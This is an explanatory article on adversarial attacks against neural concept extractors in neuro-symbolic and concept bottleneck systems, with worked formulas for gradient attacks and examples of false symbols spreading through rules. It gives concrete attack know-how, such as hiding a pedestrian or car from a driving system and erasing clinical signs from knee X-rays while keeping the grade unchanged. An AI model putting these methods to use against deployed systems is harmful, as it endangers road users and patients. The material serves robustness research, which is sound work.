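# Adversarial attacks on neural concept extractors and the spread of false symbols through symbolic inference

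## How neural networks produce symbols and how they are attacked

Many AI systems divide a task between a neural network and a set of explicit rules. The network converts raw input, such as a photograph or a doctor's note, into named statements like "red light", "pedestrian" or "patient has hypertension". The rules then produce an answer from those statements. These systems are called neuro-symbolic, and they are appealing because a person can read the statements, check the rules and trace how the system reached an answer. The network is the concept extractor, the statements are symbols or concepts, and the part that applies the rules is the symbolic engine. The engine may be a logic program, a list of if-then rules or a probabilistic model.

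Small, calculated changes to an image can make a neural network, including the extractor, give a wrong output with high confidence. In a neuro-symbolic system, that wrong output is a false symbol, meaning either one that the extractor outputs although it does not hold of the input, or one that holds but is missing from the output. The symbolic engine has no access to the image, so it cannot check the symbols against it. If the extractor misses a red light, for example, the engine applies its rules as if there were no red light.

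### From an image to an answer

Let x stand for the input, z for the list of symbols and y for the answer. The extractor assigns probabilities to the symbols, and the engine turns these into an answer:

x → p(z | x) → y

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) follows a dashcam image through such a pipeline. The extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9, "pedestrian" 0.2 and "green light" 0.1. The engine has one rule, which is that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

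One way to connect the two parts is to keep only the symbols whose probability is above a threshold and pass them on as facts, without their probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, only "red light" remains, and the engine derives "stop". *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (2022) describes a working system of this kind that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Its threshold is based on the distribution of the object detector's confidence values. Detections above the threshold become facts for a solver in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes the rules, but a perception module still supplies the scene as a list of facts.

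Applying a threshold to a score keeps only whether the score is above or below it. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same fact, so an attacker gains nothing by pushing a score further once it has crossed the threshold.

The alternative is to hand over the probabilities themselves. The engine then considers every combination of symbols, keeps those from which the rules give the answer y, and adds up their probabilities:

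P(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · 1[rules and z entail y]

The sum runs over all combinations z, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the dashcam image, if the symbols are independent of each other, the four relevant combinations are these:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
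| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The probability of "stop" is 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.92. The green light does not affect this result because the rule does not mention it. When the rules forbid some combinations, Marconato and colleagues also divide by a constant so that the probabilities of the possible answers add up to one.

Multiplying the separate probabilities is a modelling choice that treats the symbols as independent given the input. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) points out that several widely used systems do this, and that no system that does so can represent every pattern of dependence. For example, such an extractor cannot express "a pedestrian or a red light, but certainly not both".

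Some designs fall between the two interfaces. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, pick the single most probable combination of symbols and then measure how well each answer fits the rules. On the dashcam image they pick a red light with no pedestrian, which discards the 0.2 probability of a pedestrian much as a threshold does. Marconato and colleagues note that the designs they compare agree whenever the extractor puts all its probability on one combination. The designs disagree when the extractor is uncertain, as a partly successful attack often leaves it.

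### Concept bottleneck models and DeepProbLog

Concept bottleneck models are the simplest architecture with a layer of named symbols. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write them as f(g(x)), where a network g predicts a list of concepts from the image x, and a second function f predicts the class from that list alone. One of their models predicts which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. Another predicts the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using 10 graded clinical signs such as bone spurs.

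The function f is learned rather than written by hand as rules. For the birds, it is a single linear layer with a learned weight for each attribute, and for the knees, it is a small neural network. Concept bottleneck models still belong with rule-based systems because in both, the image affects the answer only through the concepts.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In the first, they trained f on the true concepts and g separately. In the second, they trained g first and then fitted f to g's predictions. In the third, they trained both together, with a weight λ that balances concept errors against class errors. Joint training gave an error of 19.9% on bird species, compared with about 24% for the other two methods and 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. All three bottleneck models had an error of only about 3% on individual attributes.

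*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes two interfaces between g and f. A hard bottleneck turns each concept into a yes or no before f receives it, while a soft one passes on the probabilities. These probabilities can carry information about the class that the yes-or-no values lack, which is known as leakage. An attack may therefore change the answer of a model with a soft bottleneck without moving any concept across the threshold.

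The bottleneck was meant to help people correct the model. A radiologist who recognises that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can overwrite that one value, and f recomputes the grade. An attacker exploits the grade's dependence on these values by altering the pixels so that g produces a wrong one.

DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) is the standard example of the probabilistic interface. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities, with neural predicates, which are logical predicates whose probabilities come from a neural network. Its best-known test program adds two handwritten digits. A network assigns each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and a single rule defines the answer as the sum of the two digits. To find the probability that the sum is 8, the program adds up the probabilities of the nine pairs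 from (0, 8) to (8, 0).

In a smaller example, a player wins if at least one of two coins shows heads or if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The network gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the ball is red with probability 0.5. The player loses only if all three conditions fail, so the probability of winning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. DeepProbLog also computes the gradients, the rates at which this result changes with each input probability. The gradient is 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second. Training uses the gradients to pass an error in the final answer back through the logic and into the network. An attacker who has the model can also use them to find the symbol whose probability most affects the result.

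The sum over combinations can have an enormous number of terms. Ten yes-or-no symbols have 1,024 combinations, and the 112 bird attributes would have about 5 × 10³³. DeepProbLog avoids listing the combinations one by one by compiling the rules into a compact circuit, but Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the circuit can also grow exponentially.

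The two architectures also differ in the training labels they need. Concept bottleneck models typically need images labelled for every concept. DeepProbLog can learn from final answers alone, as in the digit task, where Manhaeve and colleagues supplied only the sums. This saves labelling work, but the system may learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it assigns the wrong meanings to symbols and still gets the right final answers. For example, a driving system trained only on "stop" and "go" may report pedestrians as red lights, because both lead to "stop". Because false symbols can appear without an attack, a fair test of an attack has to compare the symbols before and after it.

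### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change. It usually limits how much the value of each pixel may change, while allowing any number of pixels to change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss J, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker leaves the weights θ alone and adjusts the input x to increase the loss for the correct label y:

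x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method starts from the gradient ∇ₓJ, whose sign at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel raises or lowers the loss. The method keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction.

To illustrate the attack, suppose a two-pixel detector computes a score for "red light" of 14x₁ − 10x₂ − 2.2, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the score is 8.4 − 4.0 − 2.2 = 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.90, as in the dashcam image. The light is red, so the correct label is "present", and the gradient of the usual loss is about −1.4 for the first pixel and +1.0 for the second. The attacker changes each pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign. With a budget of 0.1, this darkens the first pixel to 0.5 and brightens the second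 to 0.5. The new score is 7.0 − 5.0 − 2.2 = −0.2, and the probability falls to 0.45.

The probability of "red light" is now below the 0.5 threshold, so the symbol is dropped and the driving rule yields "go". With "pedestrian" still at 0.2, the probabilistic engine gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.56, down from 0.92.

The two weights in this toy example are large so that changing two pixels is enough. Real detectors have far more inputs, which is central to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of these attacks. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by ε × m × n. Here that is 0.1 × 12 × 2 = 2.4. The shift is also 2.4 with 10,000 pixels, weights of average size 0.012 and a budget of 0.02, which is about five steps on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels. Changes too small to notice add up because they all push the score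 in the same direction, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

For a linear detector with a logistic output, the method finds the exact worst-case change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a detector of this kind that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the changes were plainly visible, but people could still read the digits.

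Deep networks are not linear, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with L for the loss and α for the step size:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

If a step moves a pixel outside the budget, the projection Π sets it to the nearest allowed value. On the two-pixel detector with α = 0.04, the first pixel goes from 0.60 to 0.56 and then to 0.52. The next step would take it to 0.48, so the projection sets it to the limit of 0.50. The result matches the single step because this detector is linear. On a deep network, taking repeated steps usually produces much more damaging changes than a single step.

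Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would do no better. The restarts could all have missed a rare point with a much higher loss, so a failed attack does not prove that no attack would succeed. The method has still become the usual test for defences, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) confirms.

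Attacks on text need different techniques from attacks on images because words cannot be changed by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth, the way pixel values can. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds in its catalogue of attacks that altered text also has to preserve the original meaning.

### What the attacker can do, know and aim for

All the attacks above target a trained model in use, which NIST calls evasion. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or alters training data. One form plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker must therefore control both the training data and the image later given to the model.

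The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the timing of the attack. The gradient formulas assume a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, and researchers use this assumption to measure the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change; if it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to create adversarial examples, and try them on the real target, since such examples often transfer from one network to another. Neuro-symbolic systems may make querying easier, because a system that displays its symbols to explain an answer also shows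 an outsider which symbols have begun to change.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Experiments report an attack success rate, the share of eligible inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. If the model has an intermediate layer of symbols, the attacker can also choose whether to change the final answer or a symbol. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked the concepts alone. Their erasure attacks push the score of a present concept below the threshold, and their introduction attacks raise the score of an absent one above it. Both must keep the predicted class the same, so checking only the class would not reveal the attack.

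Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attack the relation between symbols and answer. One example is the rule that anything that is not octagonal is not a stop sign. A successful attack produces an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign, although the concept "octagonal" is no longer detected. This is possible because small add-on classifiers read the concepts from the hidden layers of an ordinary network, and the network's answer does not depend on those readings. In a strict bottleneck, by contrast, the answer comes only from the concepts.

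The attacker does not edit the rules in any of these attacks. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) states this condition explicitly for backdoors. The attacker may replace the image with an altered one, but may not change the symbolic program or any other information the program receives. The attacker can therefore influence the answer only by changing p(z | x). The engine's inference remains valid, so an attacker who wants a particular answer must find symbols from which the rules produce it. In the digit program, no such symbols exist for a sum of 19, so no change to the images can produce that answer.

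## How one false symbol changes later conclusions

A false symbol may affect nothing else, change the final answer, or even change other symbols that the extractor had read correctly. The outcome depends on the rules and the extractor's confidence in the other symbols. Checking the inference does not help because, as Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CPUNeSy*, a valid derivation from a premise that misrepresents its source is as convincing as an invented chain of reasoning.

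### A constraint that makes a second digit wrong

Teso (2020), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, works through a small example. A system reads two images of handwritten digits from 1 to 4 and is told in advance that the digits add up to 5. The DeepProbLog program described earlier computes an unknown sum, so misreading one digit changes the sum but not the other digit. Here the sum is fixed, so only the pairs (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1) are possible.

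The images show a 1 and a 4. For the first image, the network gives the digits 1 to 4 the probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The second image is hard to read, and its probabilities are almost uniform, with 0.251 for the digit 4 and about 0.2497 for each of the others. The system multiplies the two probabilities for every pair, discards the pairs that break the rule, and rescales the rest to add up to one. It then outputs the most probable pair.

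An attacker now alters the first image alone, and its probabilities become (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0).

| Pair | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 0.9 × 0.251 = 0.2259 | 0.1 × 0.251 = 0.0251 |
| (2, 3) | 0.1 × 0.2497 = 0.0250 | 0.9 × 0.2497 = 0.2247 |
| (3, 2) and (4, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.2509 | 0.2498 |
| Output | (1, 4), probability 0.90 | (2, 3), probability 0.90 |

Before the attack, the rule is useful because a system without it would also choose (1, 4), but with a probability of only 0.23. After the attack, a system without the rule would output (2, 4), which has one wrong digit. The rule excludes that pair because 2 and 4 add up to 6, so the system chooses the most probable remaining pair, (2, 3). The second image has not changed and its probabilities still slightly favour 4, but the system now reads it as a 3.

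The system assigns the wrong answer as much confidence as it assigned the correct one. The total probability of the pairs that obey the rule also barely changes, from 0.2509 to 0.2498, so a monitor that compared the network's output with the rule would not raise an alarm.

The error spreads in this example even though the rule is true and the engine uses probabilities rather than bare facts. Teso adds that, depending on the rules, fooling one network can change any subset of the outputs, so protecting a single network is not enough. An attacker who knows the rules might also use them to find the smallest change that produces a chosen output. Teso picked the probabilities by hand and did not attack a real network, so the example proves that a correct rule can spread an error but gives no estimate of how often this happens.

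### When the same rule repairs the attacked digit

Suppose the second image is a clear 4, with probabilities (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.94), and the attacker makes the same change to the first image as before. The pair (1, 4) now scores 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.094, and (2, 3) scores 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Dividing by the total of 0.112 gives (1, 4) a probability of 0.84. The network still classifies the first digit as a 2, but the rule corrects the error.

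To find what separates the two cases, write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of the first and second image. The system divides both scores by the same total, so the total does not affect which pair wins. The other two pairs have a score of zero. The correct pair therefore wins exactly when

p₁(1) · p₂(4) > p₁(2) · p₂(3)

or, after rearranging,

p₂(4) / p₂(3) > p₁(2) / p₁(1)

The right-hand side measures how strongly the attacked image favours the false digit, and the left-hand side measures how strongly the other image supports the true pair. After the attack, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The left-hand side is about 1.005 when the other image is illegible and 47 when it is clear.

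To outweigh the clear image, the attacker has to raise the probability of the false 2 to about 0.98. This kind of network computes its probabilities from raw scores, and the logarithm of p₁(2) / p₁(1) is the difference between the two digits' scores. Making the network classify the 1 as a 2 takes a shift of 2.2 in that difference, and overcoming the rule as well takes a shift of about 6.0. When more symbols support the true combination, the attacker has more evidence to outweigh. If the valid combinations differ in enough symbols, a limited number of errors cannot change the answer.

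The condition applies equally to both images because the engine cannot determine which one the attacker altered. An attacker who can alter both can make them agree on (2, 3), and the rule will then confirm the error.

*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving system that uses this kind of repair. The system uses rules to infer a red light from the behaviour of other vehicles, for example when the car in front has stopped at an intersection or when a group of cars is crossing. If this conclusion contradicts the traffic light detector, the system overrides the detector. In a simulated town with 200 vehicles, the share of red lights the system recognised rose from 15% to 94%, and overall accuracy rose from 51% to 84%. In another town with 100 vehicles, that share rose only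 from 8% to 21%. The rules apply only near an intersection and only when other vehicles are moving as a group.

Bad weather and sensor noise, not an attacker, caused the detector's errors in these tests. This matters most for the more efficient version of the system, which runs the rules only when the detector's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, because an adversarial image that makes the detector confidently wrong would not trigger the rules. An attacker could also replace a correct reading of the light by falsifying the reported movements of other cars, since the rules overrule the detector.

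### Thresholds turn small changes into facts

When the engine receives only the symbols that pass a threshold, a small change near that threshold can have a large effect. For example, a warehouse robot stops if its camera detects a box, a pallet or a person in the aisle. All three are there, and the extractor gives each a probability of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the engine receives three facts and stops the robot. If an attacker lowers each probability to 0.45, the engine receives none and the robot drives on. The output of an engine that uses the probabilities would hardly change, because the probability of at least one obstacle falls only from 1 − 0.45³ = 0.91 to 1 − 0.55³ = 0.83.

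A rule that requires several symbols together has the opposite weakness. Suppose a door opens only if a camera recognises a badge, a uniform and a familiar face. Raising each probability from 0.45 to 0.55 pushes all three symbols over the threshold, so they count as facts and the door opens. If the rule used the probabilities instead, and the symbols were independent, the probability that all three are present would rise from 0.09 to only 0.17. In both examples, the threshold discards the doubt about each symbol before the rule combines them.

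Thresholds can also stop an attack, since a change that does not cross them has no effect. Attackers therefore look for symbols already close to a threshold.

Some systems pass on symbols without probabilities. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) describes one in which a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, writes down what it recognises. For a picture of two numbers, it might write "640, 280". A program converts the numbers to binary, and a logical circuit adds them exactly to get 920. If the model wrote 840 instead of 640, the circuit would compute 1,120, and its input would contain no sign that the first digit was doubtful.

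### Facts that several rules share

Many rule sets derive intermediate facts and use them more than once. An error in one symbol then reaches every conclusion that depends on those facts. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *DeepSWIP*, give a compact rule set for photographs of simple objects. One network reports the shape and another the size. Spheres and cylinders are rollable, while cubes, cylinders and hexagonal blocks have a flat base. Cones and pyramids are pointed. From these facts, the program derives four conclusions:

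- An object can roll if it is rollable.
- It can be stacked if it has a flat base, or if it is small and not pointed.
- It is stable if it has a flat base.
- It is risky on a shelf if it is rollable, or if it is large and pointed.

Applying the rules to different misreadings of a large cube gives these results:

| The large cube is read as | Can roll | Can be stacked | Stable | Risky on a shelf |
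|---|---|---|---|---|
| a large cube (correct) | no | yes | yes | no |
| a large hexagonal block | no | yes | yes | no |
| a small cube | no | yes | yes | no |
| a large cylinder | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a large cone | no | no | no | yes |
| a large sphere | yes | no | no | yes |

Misreading the cube as a sphere reverses all four conclusions, but misreading it as a hexagonal block changes none. The number of wrong symbols is therefore a poor measure of the damage. A second rule that leads to the same conclusion can also limit the damage. If a small cube is misread as a small sphere, the program still concludes that it can be stacked, because the object is small and not pointed.

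What an attacker can gain from one fixed false symbol likewise depends on the rules and the other symbols in the input. Reachability, a measure used later for backdoors, is based on this dependence.

Errors can also travel along a chain, as in the addition circuit of Chen and colleagues, which passes a carry from each position to the next. The sum of 499 and 501 is 1,000, but if the extractor reads 501 as 500, the circuit returns 999, so one wrong input digit changes every digit of the result.

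Keeping a record of dependencies makes the damage easier to undo. Li and colleagues propose a design that stores each derived conclusion with the premises that support it. When someone withdraws a premise, the system also removes the stored conclusions that depend on it. This helps only after someone discovers that the premise is false.

### Missing symbols that count as false

Under the rule "go unless a pedestrian is seen", the engine derives "go" if the extractor misses the pedestrian. An attacker can therefore cause this conclusion by removing the pedestrian symbol, without adding a symbol that supports going.

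The rule relies on the closed-world assumption, which *Know your exceptions* (2024) explains as treating whatever a knowledge base does not mention as false. Logic programs often implement it through negation as failure, in which "not pedestrian" holds whenever the program cannot derive "pedestrian". This avoids having to list everything that is absent from a street, but it also means that "not pedestrian" holds both when the road is empty and when the extractor fails to detect a pedestrian.

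Real driving rules use such defaults in chains. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with 35 rules for driving decisions, written in answer set programming, and prints the system's justification for a move into the left lane. The car may change lanes because the left lane is clear. The lane counts as clear because there is "no evidence" that it is not, which in turn holds because no bicycle, motorbike, car or pedestrian has been reported. If an attacker hides another car in the left lane from the extractor, the same reasoning permits the move.

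The rule for accelerating has the same structure. It applies unless the car is above the speed limit, its lane is blocked or the light is red. If the symbol for one of these conditions is missing, that exception does not apply. Kothawade and colleagues state that the decisions are correct only if the rules and the input are correct. They measured the running time on hand-annotated street scenes, so those tests did not show how a detector that misses objects would affect the decisions.

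Logic programming has had a partial remedy for decades. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second, explicit kind of negation, which lets a program distinguish "there is known to be no pedestrian" from "no pedestrian has been reported". Ontologies, formal descriptions of the objects and relations in a domain, usually make the same distinction through an open-world assumption. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) gives the example of checking whether there are known to be no vulnerable road users near the road.

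If the rule is "go if the road is known to be clear", the attacker has to introduce the symbol "clear" as well as hide the pedestrian. However, the car does not move when the extractor outputs neither symbol. The protection also disappears if the system computes the probability of "clear" as one minus the probability of "pedestrian", as it does when a neural predicate has only the values yes and no, because lowering one probability then raises the other.

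A cautious default can also hinder an attacker. AUTO-DISCERN can set the speed limit to the lower of the posted limit and a reasonable speed for the location. If the extractor reads a 35 sign in a city as 85, the car still keeps to the reasonable city speed. The rule does not protect against a sign misread as a very low limit, which would slow the car down.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Two errors can cancel out. In one task used by Chen and colleagues, the input is several handwritten zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Misreading any one digit reverses the answer, and misreading a second restores it.

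Chen and colleagues measured the effect of wrong symbols on four tasks, including this one and a driving task. They started from the true symbols, flipped each with a fixed probability, and passed the result to a circuit that encodes the rules exactly. Without flips, every answer was correct. As flips became more frequent, accuracy on the answers fell, but never below the share of images whose symbols were all correct. The difference is the share of images with a correct answer despite at least one false symbol. With three binary digits and a 10% chance of flipping each, all three are right in 72.9% of cases, while the answer is right in 75.6%. These flips were random, whereas an attacker would choose one that changes the answer.

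Reasoning shortcuts also produce right answers from wrong symbols, but they do so systematically and without an attack. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training items, each labeled with the sum of its digits. Images of a 4 and a 5 have the label 9, and images of a 2 and a 3 have the label 5. A network could learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 2 as 4 and 3 as 1. Both sums would still be correct, so training on them would not correct the network. The error appears only with a new combination, such as a 2 and a 4, for which the system would add 4 and 3 and answer 7 instead of 6.

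Marra and colleagues describe an even simpler shortcut. If the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third, a network can satisfy it by labeling every image as 0.

More data of the same kind may not help. Marconato and colleagues show that when several combinations of symbols lead to the same answer under the rules, a sufficiently flexible network can learn wrong meanings for the symbols and still fit the final answers perfectly, even with unlimited, error-free training data. The rule about pedestrians and red lights gives the same answer for different combinations, so the driving system described earlier can keep confusing the two, which makes its explanations wrong even when it is right to stop.

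The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the extractor in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. The extractor labels a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance follows the new rule and drives towards the pedestrian.

A shortcut could also make an attack easier. If the extractor reports both hazards through the single symbol "red light", an attacker who suppresses that symbol removes both at once. Accuracy on the final answers would not reveal this weakness, so finding it requires images that people have labelled with the correct symbols.

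### Extractor errors in counterfactual queries

Some systems also answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Such counterfactual queries combine evidence about the actual situation with an assumption that changes part of it. Habib and colleagues study them in DeepProbLog programs. Their method runs the neural networks once and fixes their output probabilities. It then replaces the rules that define the assumed fact with the assumed value. With E for the evidence and Y for the outcome under the assumption, the answer is

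Q = P(Y and E) / P(E)

An extractor error can change the answer, Q, only through probabilities that still affect the numerator or denominator. If the assumption replaces a symbol, errors in the network that would have supplied it may no longer matter. A small error in a probability that remains relevant changes Q by roughly the error times the gradient of Q with respect to that probability. Habib and colleagues prove an upper bound on this gradient that grows in proportion to 1 / P(E), so the answer can become very sensitive to the extractor when the evidence E is improbable.

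Their traffic example makes the effect easy to compute. Rain has a probability of 0.2 and roadworks 0.1, and the two together count as an incident. A network reports the probability q that traffic is queuing. Either a queue or an incident causes congestion, and an incident also causes rerouting. Given that the road was congested and it was raining, the question is whether there would have been rerouting if the road had not been congested.

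Rerouting does not depend on congestion in these rules, so the assumption leaves it unchanged. The observed congestion still provides information, because it could have come from a queue or from roadworks in the rain. The common factor for rain cancels, which leaves

Q = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q)

With q = 0.70, the answer is 0.137, and raising q by 0.01 lowers it by less than 0.002. With q = 0.05, congestion is much less likely and the answer is 0.69. The same increase in q then lowers the answer by 0.04, more than twenty times as much. An attacker would therefore shift the answer far more with a small change to the second image than with a small change to the first. If the question is instead whether there would have been a delay, q has no effect. The answer is 0 because the question assumes there was no congestion, and only congestion causes delays in these rules.

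Habib and colleagues tested the theory with the rules about rolling and stacking. The shape network was right on 88.9% of test images and the size network on 98.7%. For each of 500 images, they asked what would follow if the object had each of the six possible shapes. The answers about rolling and stability contained no error despite the shape network's mistakes, because the question fixed the shape and neither answer depends on size. The answers about stacking and shelf risk do depend on size, and their typical errors were 0.058 and 0.082 on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

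A second experiment used 5,000 simulated traffic episodes to estimate the effect of opening a restricted lane to all vehicles. As Habib and colleagues added sensor noise, the network's probabilities for congested traffic became much less reliable. The true average traffic throughput with the lane open was 248.2. The estimate was 4.75 too low without added noise and 9.55 too low at the highest noise level. A statistical correction kept the error within 0.15, but it only works for averages over many episodes in which the lane is opened at random with known probabilities. It does not correct the answer for an individual episode, so it would not undo the damage from an attacker who alters a single input.

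## Erasing and inserting concepts in bird photographs and knee X-rays

The examples so far assume that an attacker can make the extractor report a chosen false symbol. In a 2023 AAAI paper, Sinha and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed on concept bottleneck models when they must leave the predicted class unchanged.

### How concepts can change while the class stays the same

A bottleneck model predicts the class from the concepts alone, but many combinations of concept values lead to the same class. Suppose a simple model grades a knee by averaging two signs, bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, each on a scale from 0 to 3. One knee has large spurs (3) and slight narrowing (1), so its grade is 2. An attacker alters the X-ray until the extractor outputs 1 for the spurs and 3 for the narrowing. The grade is still 2, although both extracted values are now wrong.

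The attacker has even more freedom with the bird model, which has 112 attributes and predicts whichever species has the highest total score. The attacker can erase an attribute with a small weight without making any compensating change.

To state the attack exactly, let gⱼ(x) be the score of concept j and γ the threshold above which the concept counts as present. The attacker adds a change δ to the image x. In an erasure attack, the attacker picks a set E of concepts to remove and looks for the δ that maximises

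Σ over j in E of ( 1[gⱼ(x + δ) < γ] − 1[gⱼ(x) < γ] )

under two conditions:

- f(g(x + δ)) and f(g(x)) give the same class.
- δ stays within the perturbation budget ε.

As before, a bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first bracket counts the chosen concepts that are absent after the attack, and the second subtracts those that were already absent before it. If E contains five concepts and the extractor missed one before the attack, the attacker can score at most 4.

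An introduction attack uses a set I of absent concepts and reverses the inequalities:

Σ over j in I of ( 1[gⱼ(x + δ) > γ] − 1[gⱼ(x) > γ] )

A confounding attack maximises the two sums together, under the same two conditions. With a threshold of 2, the knee example is a confounding attack because it removes the spurs and inserts the narrowing.

The brackets jump between 0 and 1 and are flat everywhere else, so their gradient cannot guide an attack. A gradient attack therefore has to lower or raise the scores themselves. It can do so in many small steps, like projected gradient descent, as long as the class does not change.

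### Bird labels and knee labels

Sinha and colleagues used a synthetic dataset of handwritten digits with concept labels and two real datasets, the bird photographs and knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They attacked 500 test images from each. Because they filtered the samples, the success rates apply only to eligible cases, not to every image a deployed model might receive.

The two real datasets differ in how the concepts relate to the class. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge labelled the birds and sometimes disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled these disagreements by majority vote within each species, so all training photographs of a species share one list of attributes. If most crows in the data had the label "black wings", every crow received it. The researchers kept only the 112 of the original 312 attributes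 that were present in at least ten species.

Radiologists assessed each knee separately, which gave 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. Four of the ten signs describe bone spurs, four describe sclerosis (a hardening of the bone), and two describe narrowing of the joint space. Two knees with the same grade can differ in these signs.

This difference affects how easily someone could detect a false concept. If an attacker erases "black wings" from a crow, the remaining list contradicts the species, and a rule could catch the contradiction. But the remaining signs in a knee X-ray may still fit the grade after an attacker erases a bone spur, in which case someone would have to look at the X-ray again to find the error.

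### How often the erasure attack worked

The erasure attack removed more than half of the targeted concepts in five of the six cases:

| Data | Ordinary attack on the class | Erasure, sequential training | Erasure, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4% | 44% | 67% |
| Birds | 1% | 56% | 66% |
| Knees | 0% | 54% | 62% |

An ordinary attack on the class removed almost none of the concepts. This is plausible for a soft bottleneck, where the class can change without any concept crossing its threshold. A robustness test that attacks only the class would therefore miss the weakness the erasure attack exploits. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) likewise finds that whether a bottleneck improves or harms robustness depends partly on whether one measures robustness at the concepts or the class.

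Joint training produced the weaker model on all three datasets, probably because the extractor also has to help predict the class and can lose some concept accuracy in doing so. A concept score that mainly helps predict the class may lie close to the concept's threshold, where a small change to the image is enough to flip the concept prediction.

In joint training, the extractor's concept accuracy depends on λ, the weight given to concept errors. On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and their model got about 3% of the individual attributes wrong, while Sinha and colleagues set it to 0.001 and theirs got 13% wrong. The joint bird model of Sinha and colleagues was therefore less accurate on concepts before any attack, and the low λ may explain part of the gap between 66% and 56%. Koh and colleagues describe sequential training as the limit of joint training as λ goes to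 infinity, so a joint model with a higher λ should behave more like a sequential one.

The ranking also does not hold for every attack. On the knee X-rays, the confounding attack affected the sequential model more than the joint model (1.06 compared with 0.57 on the measure that Sinha and colleagues used for this attack). Sequential training therefore gives at most partial protection. Even where it helped against erasure, the attacker still removed about half of the targeted concepts.

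### The harm when the class is still correct

A bottleneck model lists signs so that a doctor can see why the model gave the grade, and a doctor may decide on a treatment or a further examination because of one sign on the list. These attacks do not harm a doctor who only wants the grade, but a hospital that wants only a grade has little reason to use a bottleneck model.

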